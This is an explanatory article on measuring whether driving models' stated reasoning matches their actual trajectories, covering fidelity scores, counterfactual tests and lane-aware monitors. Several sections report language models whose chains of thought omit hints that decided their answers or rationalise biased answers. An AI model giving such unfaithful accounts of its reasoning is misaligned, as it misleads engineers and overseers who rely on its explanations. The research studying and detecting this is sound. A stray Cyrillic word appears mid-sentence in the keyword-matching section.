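# Reasoning fidelity metrics: measuring whether a language model's stated reasoning matches what an autonomous system does

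## What does reasoning fidelity compare?

Reasoning fidelity is how closely a language model's stated reasons match the behaviour they are about, and a reasoning fidelity metric is a procedure that expresses this match as a number. Fidelity matters most for autonomous systems, which are machines such as cars and robots that choose their actions without a human at the controls. Engineers now use language models either to control these machines and state the reasons for their actions, or to check machines controlled by other software and report whether they met their requirements. In both cases, people act on what the model says. Engineers use it to find the cause of a fault, and passengers and regulators use it to decide whether to trust the vehicle.

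Many of the recent experiments concern cars. A vision-language-action model for driving, or driving VLA, takes in camera images and produces text and a trajectory, which is the vehicle's path as a series of timed positions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model, which NVIDIA trained to produce a planned path and a short account of cause and effect called a Chain of Causation. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) gives "stop for the pedestrian ahead" as an example of such text. Mayumu and colleagues point out that the text and the path come from coupled but distinct parts of the network, so the design doesn't guarantee that they match. If the model has missed the pedestrian, or the car doesn't stop, they consider the sentence arguably worse than no explanation, because it encourages people to trust the system when they shouldn't.

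Researchers still often rely on this kind of text. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers on chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer, and used GPT-4o to classify the papers' claims. Of the 37 papers on autonomous systems, 14 made a central claim that depends on the text showing how the model works internally. This share is a rough estimate because the sample is small and GPT-4o did the classification.

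### Scene, action and cause

Suppose that a car's model produces the sentence "stop for the pedestrian ahead" and then a trajectory. An evaluator can compare the sentence with the scene, the action, and the cause of the action. Grounding is agreement between the statement and the scene, which here means that there is a pedestrian ahead. Reasoning-action consistency is agreement between the statement and the action, which here means that the trajectory comes to a stop. The comparison with the cause of the action measures causal dependence, the degree to which a change in the content of the stated reasoning changes what the car does.

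Each of these can hold while the others fail. Suppose a model driving a car outputs "a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb", and the sentence is grounded because she is. The car still drives on past her, so its action doesn't match the sentence. It would also have followed the same path if the sentence had been "keep going, the road is clear", so the sentence didn't influence the action.

In a second case, the street is empty and the light is red. The model produces the same sentence about stopping for a pedestrian, but the car stops because of the light and would stop whatever the sentence said about pedestrians. The statement and the action agree, even though there is no pedestrian and the stated reason did not cause the car to stop.

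Causal dependence can also occur on its own. For example, the street is empty and the light is green, but the sentence still appears and the car slows from 10 metres per second to 6 without stopping. If "keep going" replaces the sentence, the car stays at 10 metres per second. The sentence therefore affected the car's speed, even though it described neither the street nor the manoeuvre correctly.

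Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of 171 papers on reasoning in driving models. They warn that a planner may ignore a correct description or act on a wrong one. They treat closed-loop safety as separate from both problems. A car has this property if it stays safe once its own movements change what its cameras see next. Comparing a model's words with its behaviour cannot establish closed-loop safety, because a model may say it will cut across a cyclist's path and then do so.

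Researchers can score grounding and consistency from a recording of a single drive if it has reliable labels for what was on the road. Measuring causal dependence requires an experiment, because the recording contains only the text the model produced. Researchers have to edit that text, run the model again and compare the two paths. According to Tang and colleagues, an edit relevant to the action should change it in a predictable way, and an edit to irrelevant text should not change it. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a benchmark on which reasoning shaped the actions of one driving VLA, Alpamayo 1.5, but not those of another, ORION.

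### Plausible and faithful explanations

A passenger who reads "stop for the pedestrian ahead" while the car brakes will probably find the explanation convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this quality plausibility and distinguishes it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other, and a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. In the paper's example, a judge takes the explanation attached to a prediction of reoffending to be the model's actual reasons.

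Jacovi and Goldberg argue from this that tests of faithfulness should never use human ratings. People would not need the explanation if they already understood how the model decided, and without that understanding they can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlighting when to trust the system, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

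Their objection extends to correct labels, since a good explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose a car's driving model mistakes a postbox for a person and brakes because of it. "Stop for the pedestrian ahead" is then a faithful explanation of the braking. A grounding score will rightly mark the sentence as a failure because no pedestrian is there, but the error is in the model's vision. Barez and colleagues describe the opposite case, also hypothetical, in which a car's vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, the text reads "no obstacles ahead", and engineers look for the wrong fault. Grounding scores alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

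Perfect faithfulness is an unrealistic standard. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so someone who searches long enough will find an input on which the explanation doesn't match the process. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness, which may vary with the model, the task and the kind of input, instead of labeling explanations faithful or unfaithful.

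### The early tests on language models

Researchers tested for causes in language models, mostly with multiple-choice questions, before testing for them in cars. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in the input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one version, in which Turpin's team reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, according to Barez and colleagues, and the chains of thought justified the biased answers without ever mentioning the ordering.

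In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the question the same and altered the model's reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with rows of dots. By cutting it short, they found that the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. They presented each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof that reasoning is faithful.

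These designs catch different faults. Editing the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did, directly measures how much the answer causally depends on it. Planting a cue in the input shows whether the text leaves out something that influenced the answer. A car's stated reasoning could pass the editing test and fail the cue test if the sentence about the pedestrian influences what the car does, but so do the brake lights of the vehicle in front, which the text never mentions.

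In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the planted-cue test to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to produce long chains of thought. Turpin and colleagues had mainly measured the fall in accuracy, but Chen and colleagues measured how often the chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they inserted six types of hint, including flattery of the user's opinion and answers hidden in metadata, into questions from two standard benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains that left the hint out were on average longer than those that acknowledged it.

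Both models date from early 2025, and their rates do not apply to other models. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' caution that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The basic finding that a fluent chain of thought can omit what decided the answer still holds.

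### Explaining oneself and judging another system

In all of these experiments, a model gives reasons for its own output. A verification tool, by contrast, is software that judges whether another system meets its requirements, here using a language model.

If ordinary control software drives the car and a language model reads the log and camera footage afterwards, the model might write, "The car stopped for the pedestrian ahead." The wording is almost the same as before, but it now describes a machine in which the model has no part. Whether the claim is true therefore doesn't depend on whether the model knows its own reasoning. Someone with good enough records of the car can check it.

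Even the "for" in that sentence can be checked against the car's control software. An engineer can rerun the scene in a simulator without the pedestrian and see whether the software still stops the vehicle. If the software has a formal description, a model checker can answer the same question by working through every state that the described system can reach.

The closest older idea is the measure Jacovi and Goldberg report as "fidelity". It applies when an explanation is itself a small model that can make decisions, such as a decision tree, and it is the share of the original model's decisions that the explanation reproduces. Like reasoning fidelity, it measures accuracy about another system.

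A verification tool may also write out a chain of thought before giving its verdict, and that text may not reflect how the tool reached the verdict. This matters to a reviewer who accepts the verdict because the reasoning looks sound. But faithfulness is separate from correctness, since a tool can give correct verdicts even if its stated reasoning is unfaithful, and can be wrong about the car every time even if that reasoning is faithful.

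### The basic measures

To grade a claim, an evaluator needs an oracle, the source of the correct answer. Mayumu and colleagues, for example, used labels for the objects around the car to decide whether a pedestrian was there. Software produced those labels, and software-generated labels can be wrong.

A judge is a model that scores whether two things agree, such as a sentence and a trajectory. Young used a panel of three language models to help decide whether a chain of thought had acknowledged a hint. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the choice of method can affect the result.

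For tools that raise alarms, the usual measures are precision, recall and F1. Suppose a verification tool reviews 100 recorded drives, and in 10 of them the car failed to stop for a pedestrian. The tool raises 12 alarms, and 8 are correct.

- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 8 / 12, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the tool catches: 8 / 10, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 73%.

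Accuracy alone would make the tool look better than it is. It judged 94 of the 100 drives correctly, but a tool that never raised an alarm would have judged 90 correctly and missed all 10 that warranted one.

Trajectories need measures of distance. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between matching points of two trajectories, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between their end points. If d₁ to dₙ are the distances at n successive moments, then

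ADE = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n and FDE = dₙ.

Suppose a human driver, stopping for the pedestrian, had covered 8, 13, 15 and 15 metres after one, two, three and four seconds, and the model planned 8, 14, 18 and 21 metres along the same line. The gaps are 0, 1, 3 and 6 metres, so ADE is 2.5 metres and FDE is 6. A reader can't tell from either number that the human stopped and the model's car did not. A large error is also not always a fault. Tang and colleagues note that displacement measures may penalise safe behaviour that differs from the recorded drive.

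Many driving models produce several candidate trajectories, and researchers often report minADE, the error of the candidate closest to the recorded trajectory. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) reports it alongside the error of the most likely candidate, which describes how the agent performs if it controls the car. minADE is the more optimistic figure because picking the closest candidate requires the recorded trajectory, which a car doesn't have while driving.

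ADE and FDE can also measure causal dependence. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses them to compare two trajectories from the same model, one before and one after a change to its reasoning or its images. A large distance then means the change had a large effect, and the human driver's trajectory is not used. The two trajectories may differ even when nothing relevant has changed, for example when only the random seed differs. This distance is the noise floor, and only distance above it counts as an effect.

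### An unsettled term

Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent and formal definition of faithfulness in 2020, and *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, still finds no consensus. Its own definition requires that the model's reasoning and answer take a consistent stance, and that altering the reasoning change the stance of what follows. The definition does not depend on whether the reasoning is true. Wang and colleagues trace some of the confusion to research on hallucination, where "faithful" commonly means true to the user's input, a meaning closer to grounding.

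The term "reasoning fidelity" is also used inconsistently. Mayumu and colleagues define faithfulness by the causes of the trajectory, but the 42.5% they report as Alpamayo-R1's overall reasoning fidelity combines a score for agreement with the scene and a score for agreement with the action. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), a study of language models that screen job applicants, uses "fidelity" to mean observable consistency among a model's assessments, the résumé and the permissions in force. It expressly excludes the model's internal computation.

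*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) defines reasoning fidelity as an agent's ability to build and revise a trace of belief formation that "mirrors human causal reasoning patterns", so the comparison is with people. This definition and that of Mayumu and colleagues can rank the same two models in opposite orders. A model that reasoned about the pedestrian as a careful human would, and then drove on, could do well by the human standard but would lose marks under Mayumu and colleagues' definition for failing to stop. A model that wrote in shorthand no human would think in, but named every relevant object and followed the path it announced, would get full marks under their definition and might fail as a simulation of human thought.

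## How is a stated reason scored against what happened?

To score a stated reason such as "stop for the pedestrian ahead", software must first turn it into claims it can check against a recording: there is a pedestrian, and the car stops. Mayumu and colleagues published a procedure for this in May 2026 and applied it to Alpamayo-R1. The procedure gives one score for entity fidelity, which measures grounding, and another for action fidelity, which measures reasoning-action consistency.

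They took 100 clips from an NVIDIA driving dataset and ran the 10-billion-parameter version of the model three times on each, changing only the random seed, for 300 runs in all. The clips come with camera video, a record of the car's motion, and software-labelled positions of nearby automobiles, people, trailers and trams. According to the model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), which uses the model's newer name, the trajectory covers the next 6.4 seconds in 64 steps. The guide to the code, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, says the released weights lack the reinforcement learning that NVIDIA's researchers had used to make the text and the action consistent.

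### From a sentence to a number

The software searches each explanation for keywords that stand for 10 kinds of object and 10 kinds of action. It then looks up the labelled objects within half a second of the moment of prediction and sorts them by position. If x is the distance ahead of the car in metres and y the distance to the side, the zones are:

- lead vehicle: x > 0 and |y| < 4
- pedestrian: |x| < 30 and |y| < 15
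- adjacent vehicle: 2 ≤ |y| < 8
- cross traffic: |y| > 5 and |x| < 20

Let N be the set of objects that the explanation names, P the set of objects present in the scene, and R the set of objects present and close enough to be relevant. Then

entity fidelity = |N ∩ P| / |N ∪ R|.

The numerator counts the objects that are both named and present, and the denominator counts every object that is either named or relevant. This is nearly a Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of items in either. Unlike Jaccard, it gives an explanation credit for naming an object that is present but outside the relevant zone, and no penalty for leaving it out. Mayumu and colleagues chose an overlap because both kinds of error matter on the road. An invented obstacle can cause a needless stop, and a missed one can cause a collision.

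Action fidelity is 1 if the planned trajectory satisfies a rule for the announced action and 0 if it doesn't. The paper gives three rules:

- stop: the speed at the end of the trajectory is below 0.5 m/s
- slow down: the change in speed is below −1.0, a threshold the paper gives in m/s²
- turn: the car moves more than 1.0 m sideways in the stated direction

Overall fidelity is the unweighted average of the two scores. Mayumu and colleagues calculated it for the 282 runs that had usable obstacle labels. In a separate phase, they compared the announced action with the trajectory without considering the objects in the scene. The rates for individual actions come from that phase.

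| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Entity fidelity | 35.3% |
| Action fidelity | 49.6% |
| Overall fidelity | 42.5% |
| Hallucinations (objects named but absent) | 25 cases, 8.9% |
| Missed pedestrians | 94 cases, 33.3% |
| Announced stops that the trajectory carried out | 62.1% |
| Announced slowing that the trajectory carried out | 69.0% |
| Announced lane keeping that the trajectory carried out | 100% |

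Mayumu and colleagues repeat the headline figures in the abstract of a later version of their paper, and conclude that nobody can rely on this kind of explanation for safety assurance. The conclusion may well be right, but several of the figures measure something different from what their names suggest.

### Different explanations of the same scene

For 88 of the 100 clips, changing only the random seed changed the model's explanation. The 300 runs produced 158 distinct texts. Mayumu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model draws its explanation from a broad range of possibilities instead of deriving it from the scene.

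Some of the variation may be harmless. "Slow for the car ahead" and "decelerate behind the lead vehicle" are counted as two explanations because the wording differs, although they mean the same thing. The seed also affects the trajectory, so a model behind a parked van might plan to wait in one run and to pass in another, and explain each plan correctly. To check for this, a researcher would have to see whether the runs with different explanations also had different trajectories.

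The paper's formal condition for perfect faithfulness would count against such a model. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells us about another, and requires that

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0,

where R is the reasoning, T the trajectory and X the scene. In words, once we know the scene, the reasoning should tell us nothing more about the trajectory. But if the model sometimes waits behind the van and sometimes passes it, an accurate explanation tells us which of the two it will do. A model whose text had no connection to its trajectory would meet the condition perfectly.

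Unless the seed stays fixed, these differences also add to the noise floor in the study's later phase, which uses blurred and partly covered images.

### What the average hides

Suppose a car is travelling at 8 m/s towards a stopped car, and a pedestrian steps off the kerb 12 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right. The model's explanation is "stop for the lead vehicle and the cross traffic", but there is no cross traffic. The planned trajectory ends at 0.2 m/s.

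The explanation names the lead vehicle, which is there, and cross traffic, which isn't. It leaves out the pedestrian. One object is both named and present, and three objects are named or relevant, so entity fidelity is 1/3. The final speed is below 0.5 m/s, so action fidelity is 1. The overall score is

(1/3 + 1) / 2 = 2/3, or 67%.

This score is far above the study's average of 42.5%, although the explanation invented one hazard and omitted a person in the road. Naming the pedestrian would have raised the score to 83%, so the omission lowered it by 17 percentage points, whereas failing to stop would have lowered it by 50. Another model might name the lead vehicle and the pedestrian, invent nothing, and plan a trajectory that ends at 1 m/s. It would get 100% for entities, 0% for the action and 50% overall, ranking below the model that left the pedestrian out. The study gives no justification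 for weighting the errors this way, and the weights result only from averaging a fraction with a yes/no score.

Entity fidelity has a similar problem on its own. In the same scene, an explanation that names only the lead vehicle scores 1/2, and so does one that names the lead vehicle, the pedestrian and two objects that don't exist. Precision and recall would separate them, because the short explanation has 100% precision and 50% recall, while the long one has 50% precision and 100% recall.

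The study's figures suggest that the two scores don't measure a common quality. The standard deviation is 31.0 points for entity fidelity, 49.1 for action fidelity and 26.2 for the overall score, which is their average. If the scores were unrelated, the standard deviation of the average would be about 29. The actual 26.2 implies a correlation of roughly −0.2, so runs with higher entity fidelity tended to have slightly lower action fidelity.

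Averaging also affects how to interpret the link between fidelity and trajectory error. Runs with a fidelity of at least 0.5 had a mean ADE of 1.694 metres, while the rest had a mean of 2.278 metres, which is 34.5% higher. Mayumu and colleagues therefore call fidelity "a predictive safety signal" and cite the difference as evidence about entity fidelity in particular. But if the cut-off applies to the overall score, entity fidelity hardly affects which group a run falls into. A run that passes the action test scores at least 0.5 whatever objects it names, and one that fails reaches 0.5 only with a perfect entity score. So the comparison is mostly between trajectories that matched the announced action and those that didn't.

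The evidence is modest even for actions. The gap is 0.58 metres, while the study's baseline trajectory error has a standard deviation of 1.75 metres across runs. The three runs on each clip share a scene, so they aren't independent, and the paper gives no confidence interval. Difficult scenes might also cause both the mismatches and the larger errors.

One remedy is to report the scores separately, as *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does. It tests driving VLAs in simulated scenarios with one critical object each and records how often the text mentions that object, mentions objects that aren't there, contradicts itself, and announces a change of speed that matches the action. When the driving VLA ORION was 10 to 20 metres from a pedestrian in its lane, its text mentioned the pedestrian only 25.4% of the time, but its stated intention matched its action 82% of the time. Averaging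 the two scores to about 54% would hide this difference.

### The missed pedestrians

The abstract by Mayumu and colleagues describes the 94 cases as "94 missed pedestrians in one-third of pedestrian-relevant scenes". The arithmetic doesn't support this description, because the one-third is 94 divided by 282, the number of all runs with obstacle labels, whether or not a pedestrian was nearby.

The paper doesn't give the number of runs in which a pedestrian was relevant, which is needed to calculate how often the model left out a pedestrian it should have mentioned. Given the study's definition of a miss, that rate could be anywhere from 33.3%, if a pedestrian was relevant in all 282 runs, to 100%, if one was relevant in only 94.

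The 94 cases are also individual runs rather than separate places. The model ran three times on each clip, so the cases could come from as few as 32 clips.

The definition of a relevant pedestrian is broad, covering anyone up to 30 metres in front of or behind the car and up to 15 metres to either side. According to NVIDIA, two of the model's four cameras face forward and one faces across to each side, so someone directly behind the car would be out of view. A pedestrian on the pavement 20 metres back would still count as missed. Some of the 94 may well be people the car was about to endanger, but the count doesn't separate them from people it had already passed.

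### Short explanations

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 to leave some details out of its stated reasoning. The labelling rules in *Alpamayo-R1* allow at most one decision about speed and one about sideways movement for each example, and only the factors that influenced those decisions. Annotators prefer the immediate cause to the background. If the car is in a queue at a red light, for example, they should name the stopped car in front and not the light.

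Entity fidelity penalises an explanation that names only the cause of an action. Suppose a car stops behind a lead vehicle in a queue, with a pedestrian on the pavement, a car in the next lane and traffic crossing ahead. "Stop for the lead vehicle" gives the right cause and follows the labelling rules, but it scores 25% because it names only one of the four relevant objects. To score 100%, the model would also have to list the three objects that had no influence on its decision to stop.

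Omissions probably explain most of the low average. There were 25 hallucinations, so at most 25 runs included an invented object. Even if all of those runs scored zero, they would account for only 9 of the 65 percentage points between the 35.3% average and a perfect score. Most of the rest must come from explanations that left out something in the relevant zones or named something the labels couldn't confirm.

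Traffic lights are an example of the latter. NVIDIA's annotators could give lights, signs, lane markings and the planned route as causes, but the obstacle labels that Mayumu and colleagues list include none of these. If a pedestrian is waiting nearby, "stop for the red light" gets an entity score of zero even if the explanation is correct, whether the software treats the light as absent or ignores it.

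It is also hard to tell from an omission whether the model failed to see something. When Nguyen and colleagues placed a stopped car where it didn't block the road, Alpamayo-R1's text mentioned it 98.6% of the time from more than 20 metres away, but 56.9% of the time between 10 and 20 metres. When the car blocked the lane, the rate was 100% at both distances. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the drop as filtering for relevance, because the harmless car had moved to the edge of the view. The rate rose again to 84.5% within 10 metres, which doesn't fully fit this interpretation. Still, the model had mentioned the car almost every time from further away, so the later omissions are weak evidence that it failed to detect the car.

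A fairer test would be whether the explanation names the object that caused the action. Someone has to identify that object in each scene, which is much more work than listing everything within 30 metres. Nguyen and colleagues avoid most of that work by building scenarios around a single critical object, but the resulting scenes are simpler than most streets.

### Matching by keyword

Drivers can describe one manoeuvre in many ways. *Drive the Thoughts* gives "move over", "merge right" and "position for the upcoming turn" as examples of wording that a program has to recognise. Its researchers compiled a dictionary of 200 phrases, converted both the text and the trajectory into a fixed list of actions, and flagged a pair if the actions didn't match. They tested this on 100 explanations that human annotators had judged reliable, 26 of which didn't fit the trajectory. The program caught 9 of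 the 26 and raised 13 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.38. The dictionary wasn't enough to detect mismatches reliably, though some of the errors may come from how the программа converted the trajectory.

The results of Mayumu and colleagues may have the same problem. They report low consistency between the announced action and the trajectory in 160 of 300 runs (53.3%), but they count only 78 mismatches. Mean consistency is also only 48.3%, although the lowest rate among the four actions they discuss is 62.1%, for stopping. Both discrepancies would arise if a run scored zero whenever the software found no action it recognised. They don't say whether this happened, and low scores on other actions could explain the mean. If it did happen, excluding those runs would raise mean consistency to about 65%.

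Keyword matching can also pass a false statement. The word "pedestrian" matches any pedestrian in the zone, so an explanation could get credit for someone on the pavement when the model had missed the person in the road. The rule for lead vehicles is even looser, because it has no distance limit and covers 4 metres to each side. A car 150 metres ahead would count, and so would many cars in the next lane. *Drive the Thoughts* includes an explanation about keeping distance from a lead vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" when the vehicle is in the adjacent lane. Human annotators marked this as a hallucination, but the 4-metre rule could accept it. The 98.1% accuracy that Mayumu and colleagues report for lead vehicles is therefore less impressive.

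For *Drive the Thoughts*, annotators watched the video and found unsupported claims about the scene in 43 of 150 explanations (29%). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 8.9% hallucination rate because the explanations came from Alpamayo 1.5, the successor model, the scenes were chosen for variety, and the annotators also checked claims about lanes and gaps. It still suggests that a check limited to a few kinds of labelled object will miss many false statements.

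Language models can solve the problem of paraphrase. Nguyen and colleagues had three models extract the stated action and objects from each explanation, and settled disagreements by majority vote. On 200 samples, the results agreed almost perfectly with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) above 0.94. However, this method doesn't fix a zone that is too wide or a missing label.

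### The motion rules

The rule for stopping depends only on the speed at the end of the 6.4-second trajectory. Suppose a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) brakes steadily at 2 m/s² for a red light. It needs 7.5 seconds to stop, so it is still moving at 2.2 m/s when the trajectory ends, and the announced stop counts as a failure even though the car is braking as stated. A car that stops for a pedestrian and sets off again within 6.4 seconds also fails. A car that stops just beyond the pedestrian passes, because the rule ignores where the car stops. Some of the 37.9% of announced stops that failed may be harmless, like the first two cases, but the paper doesn't separate these from cases in which the car drove on.

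The rule for slowing down compares a change in speed with a threshold for acceleration, so the units don't match. A car that slows from 10 m/s to 6 m/s over 6.4 seconds passes if the threshold is a change of 1 m/s, but fails if it is 1 m/s², because the car's average deceleration is about 0.6 m/s². The 69.0% for slowing could change considerably depending on which threshold the software used.

Timing also causes mismatches. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, agreement between Alpamayo-R1's stated intention and its action fell from 91% when it was more than 20 metres from a crossing pedestrian to 40% within 10 metres. The model had started braking early and the car was already crawling, but its stated intention was still to slow down. A car moving at 0.8 m/s can't slow by another 1 m/s, so it would also fail the rule used by Mayumu and colleagues, however cautiously it was driving.

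Mayumu and colleagues attribute the contrast between stopping and lane keeping to the model's design. They argue that the part that produces the trajectory handles sideways movement well but has no explicit way to commit to a speed. This is hard to reconcile with *Alpamayo-R1*, in which that part outputs an acceleration and a curvature for every tenth of a second. The contrast may instead arise because the stopping test is harder. A car keeps its lane most of the time regardless of the stated reasoning, but to match a stated stop it must be almost stationary at one particular moment.

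A car can easily satisfy the rule for turning without making a turn. Mayumu and colleagues describe the rule's threshold of 1.0 metre as half a lane width, which would make the lane barely wider than a car. On a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre, a car at 10 m/s moves about 2 metres sideways from its original heading in 6.4 seconds while staying in its lane. The rule would count this as a turn, and only information about the lane could show that the driver was just following the road.

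## How can words about a manoeuvre be compared with motion data?

A driving model's text usually describes the car in relation to its surroundings, as in "keep lane", "stop before the crosswalk" and "keep distance to the lead vehicle". A trajectory records only the car's own movement. Software can calculate speed, acceleration and rate of turn from it, but not the positions of lanes, crosswalks or other vehicles, so a gentle bend in the road can be mistaken for a turn. Researchers can add information about the surroundings to the trajectory, or restrict the model to statements that the trajectory alone can confirm.

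### Which explanations are worth checking

In *Drive the Thoughts* (August 2026, revised November), Yu, Feng and Elbaum added information about the road. They wanted to use a model's explanation as a specification of what the trajectory should do, and to raise an alarm when the trajectory did something else. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator on reconstructed scenes and collected 150 explanations, each with its 6.4-second trajectory, in a dataset called DriveAlignBench. They chose the scenes for variety, so the rates they found don't describe ordinary driving.

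An explanation can only serve as a specification if it is worth following. If a model's text announces an overtaking manoeuvre into the path of an oncoming car, a trajectory that ignores the text is good news. Yu and colleagues therefore set three conditions:

- Grounded: the camera images support every fact that the explanation uses to justify the action.
- Safe: the stated action would not create a visible hazard or break a traffic rule.
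- Coherent: the facts are a plausible reason for the action.

Annotators judged the 150 explanations without seeing the trajectories, and 100 met all three conditions. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made unsupported claims about the scene, 7 called for an unsafe action and 6 were incoherent. Some failed more than one condition.

The failures were concentrated in lane changes and overtaking. Explanations were usable in 61 of 75 cases of keeping the lane and 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 10 cases of accelerating to overtake. A car in front is directly visible, whereas justifying a lane change requires working out how the lanes connect and whether there is room. Explanations for lane changes and overtaking are also the ones a safety engineer would most like to check.

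The annotators then compared the 100 usable explanations with their trajectories, using the video and an overhead view of the planned path. They found 26 pairs inconsistent because the trajectory contradicted the stated manoeuvre, omitted it or departed from it substantially. In one pair, the stated plan was to change to the left lane because of slow traffic, but the path swung left across a junction into oncoming vehicles.

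### Three ways to compare them

Yu and colleagues built three monitors, programs that check whether an explanation matches a trajectory. The second and third each add something to the comparison that the previous one lacked.

The label-matching monitor is the phrase dictionary described earlier, which had an F1 of 0.38. It accepts a pair only if every stated action, such as "decelerate" or "stop", appears in the trajectory in the right order. Flagging all 100 pairs would have given an F1 of 0.41, since it would have caught every mismatch with a precision of 26%.

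The monitor's vocabulary of actions comes from *Alpamayo-R1*, which used a similar check to reward its model during training. Yu and colleagues had to reconstruct the procedure from the published description, so NVIDIA's own version may work better. But the vocabulary covers only speed and steering, with labels such as "steer right" and "go straight", and has no term for a position in a lane.

The next monitor uses a language model as a judge. The judge receives the explanation, the car's position, speed, sideways speed and acceleration at 0.8-second intervals along the trajectory, and summary figures such as the total distance travelled. It rates consistency from 1 to 5 with a short reason, and the monitor flags any pair rated 1 or 2. This monitor doesn't need a dictionary because a language model can handle paraphrase. However, the positions are still relative to a straight line in the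 direction the car was facing at the start, so the judge has to guess how the road bends.

The lane-aware monitor adds the missing information about the road. Its software uses a detailed map to list the routes the car could follow from its current position. For each route, it adds up the squared sideways distances between the trajectory and the centre of the lane, and it keeps the route with the smallest total. It then gives the judge the original waypoints and four more quantities for each point: the distance travelled along the route, the offset from the lane centre, the change in that offset since the start, and the speed of sideways movement relative to the lane.

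These are Frenet coordinates, which *Path Diffuser* (2025) defines as the distance along a reference line and the sideways distance from it. Traffic researchers use them for the same reason. Positions in a fixed coordinate system combine the effects of road curvature and interactions between vehicles, according to *Beyond Lanes* (2026), a study of traffic flow, but measuring from the road separates the two.

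### A nudge to the left that ends on the right

One pair in the study combines the instruction "nudge left" with a trajectory that ends 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. A judge given only this figure has good reason to report a contradiction.

Relative to the lane, the car did what the explanation announced. It began 0.96 metres to the right of the lane centre and finished 0.54 metres to the left of it. If e is the offset from the centre, with left as positive, then

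Δe = 0.54 − (−0.96) = 1.50 metres.

The car moved 1.5 metres to the left within a lane that was bending to the right. At the start, the lane centre was 0.96 metres to the car's left. By the end, the lane centre was about 7.1 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so it had shifted right by roughly 8 metres while the car had shifted right by 6.6. The nudge to the left is the difference between these two shifts, and the raw coordinates include only the car's.

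Raw coordinates can also make a bad trajectory look correct. In another pair, the explanation is "turn right to avoid the cones blocking the left fork", but the path doesn't complete the turn and soon heads left. Because most of the movement was to the right of the initial heading, the judge with raw waypoints gave it 5 out of 5. The lane-aware judge gave it 1 because the path drifted to the left of a lane that bent right.

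Lane offsets depend on choosing the correct reference line, and the monitor chooses the line that best fits the trajectory it is checking. This could hide a mistake at a fork. If the explanation gives the right-hand branch as the route but the car takes the left, the left-hand branch will fit best and the offsets will be small, as though the car had followed its route. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that telling a turn from a curve in the road can require knowing the car's intended route.

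Small offsets can also be hard to interpret. The August version's example of lane keeping was a path on a left-hand curve that ended 35.2 metres to the side of the initial heading but stayed within 3.7 metres of the lane centre. The offset from the lane centre is much less misleading than the offset from the initial heading, but 3.7 metres is about the full width of a lane. To know whether the car stayed in its own lane, the judge would also need the lane's width, which the monitor doesn't provide.

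The same problem may affect other measurements of reasoning-action consistency. In one test, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* took explanations that announced a move to the left or right and checked on which side the trajectory ended. AutoVLA, another driving VLA, ended on the announced side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. The paper concludes that Alpamayo's stated direction provides almost no information about where the car will go.

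The conclusion may be correct, but the bend in the road could also explain the result. The paper's examples of Alpamayo's text include nudges around a stopped truck and construction barricades. If most of the announced moves were this small, the shape of the road would usually determine which side the trajectory ended on, and a model that nudged correctly every time could still score close to 50%. The researchers didn't test for this, but they could by measuring the same trajectories from the lane centre.

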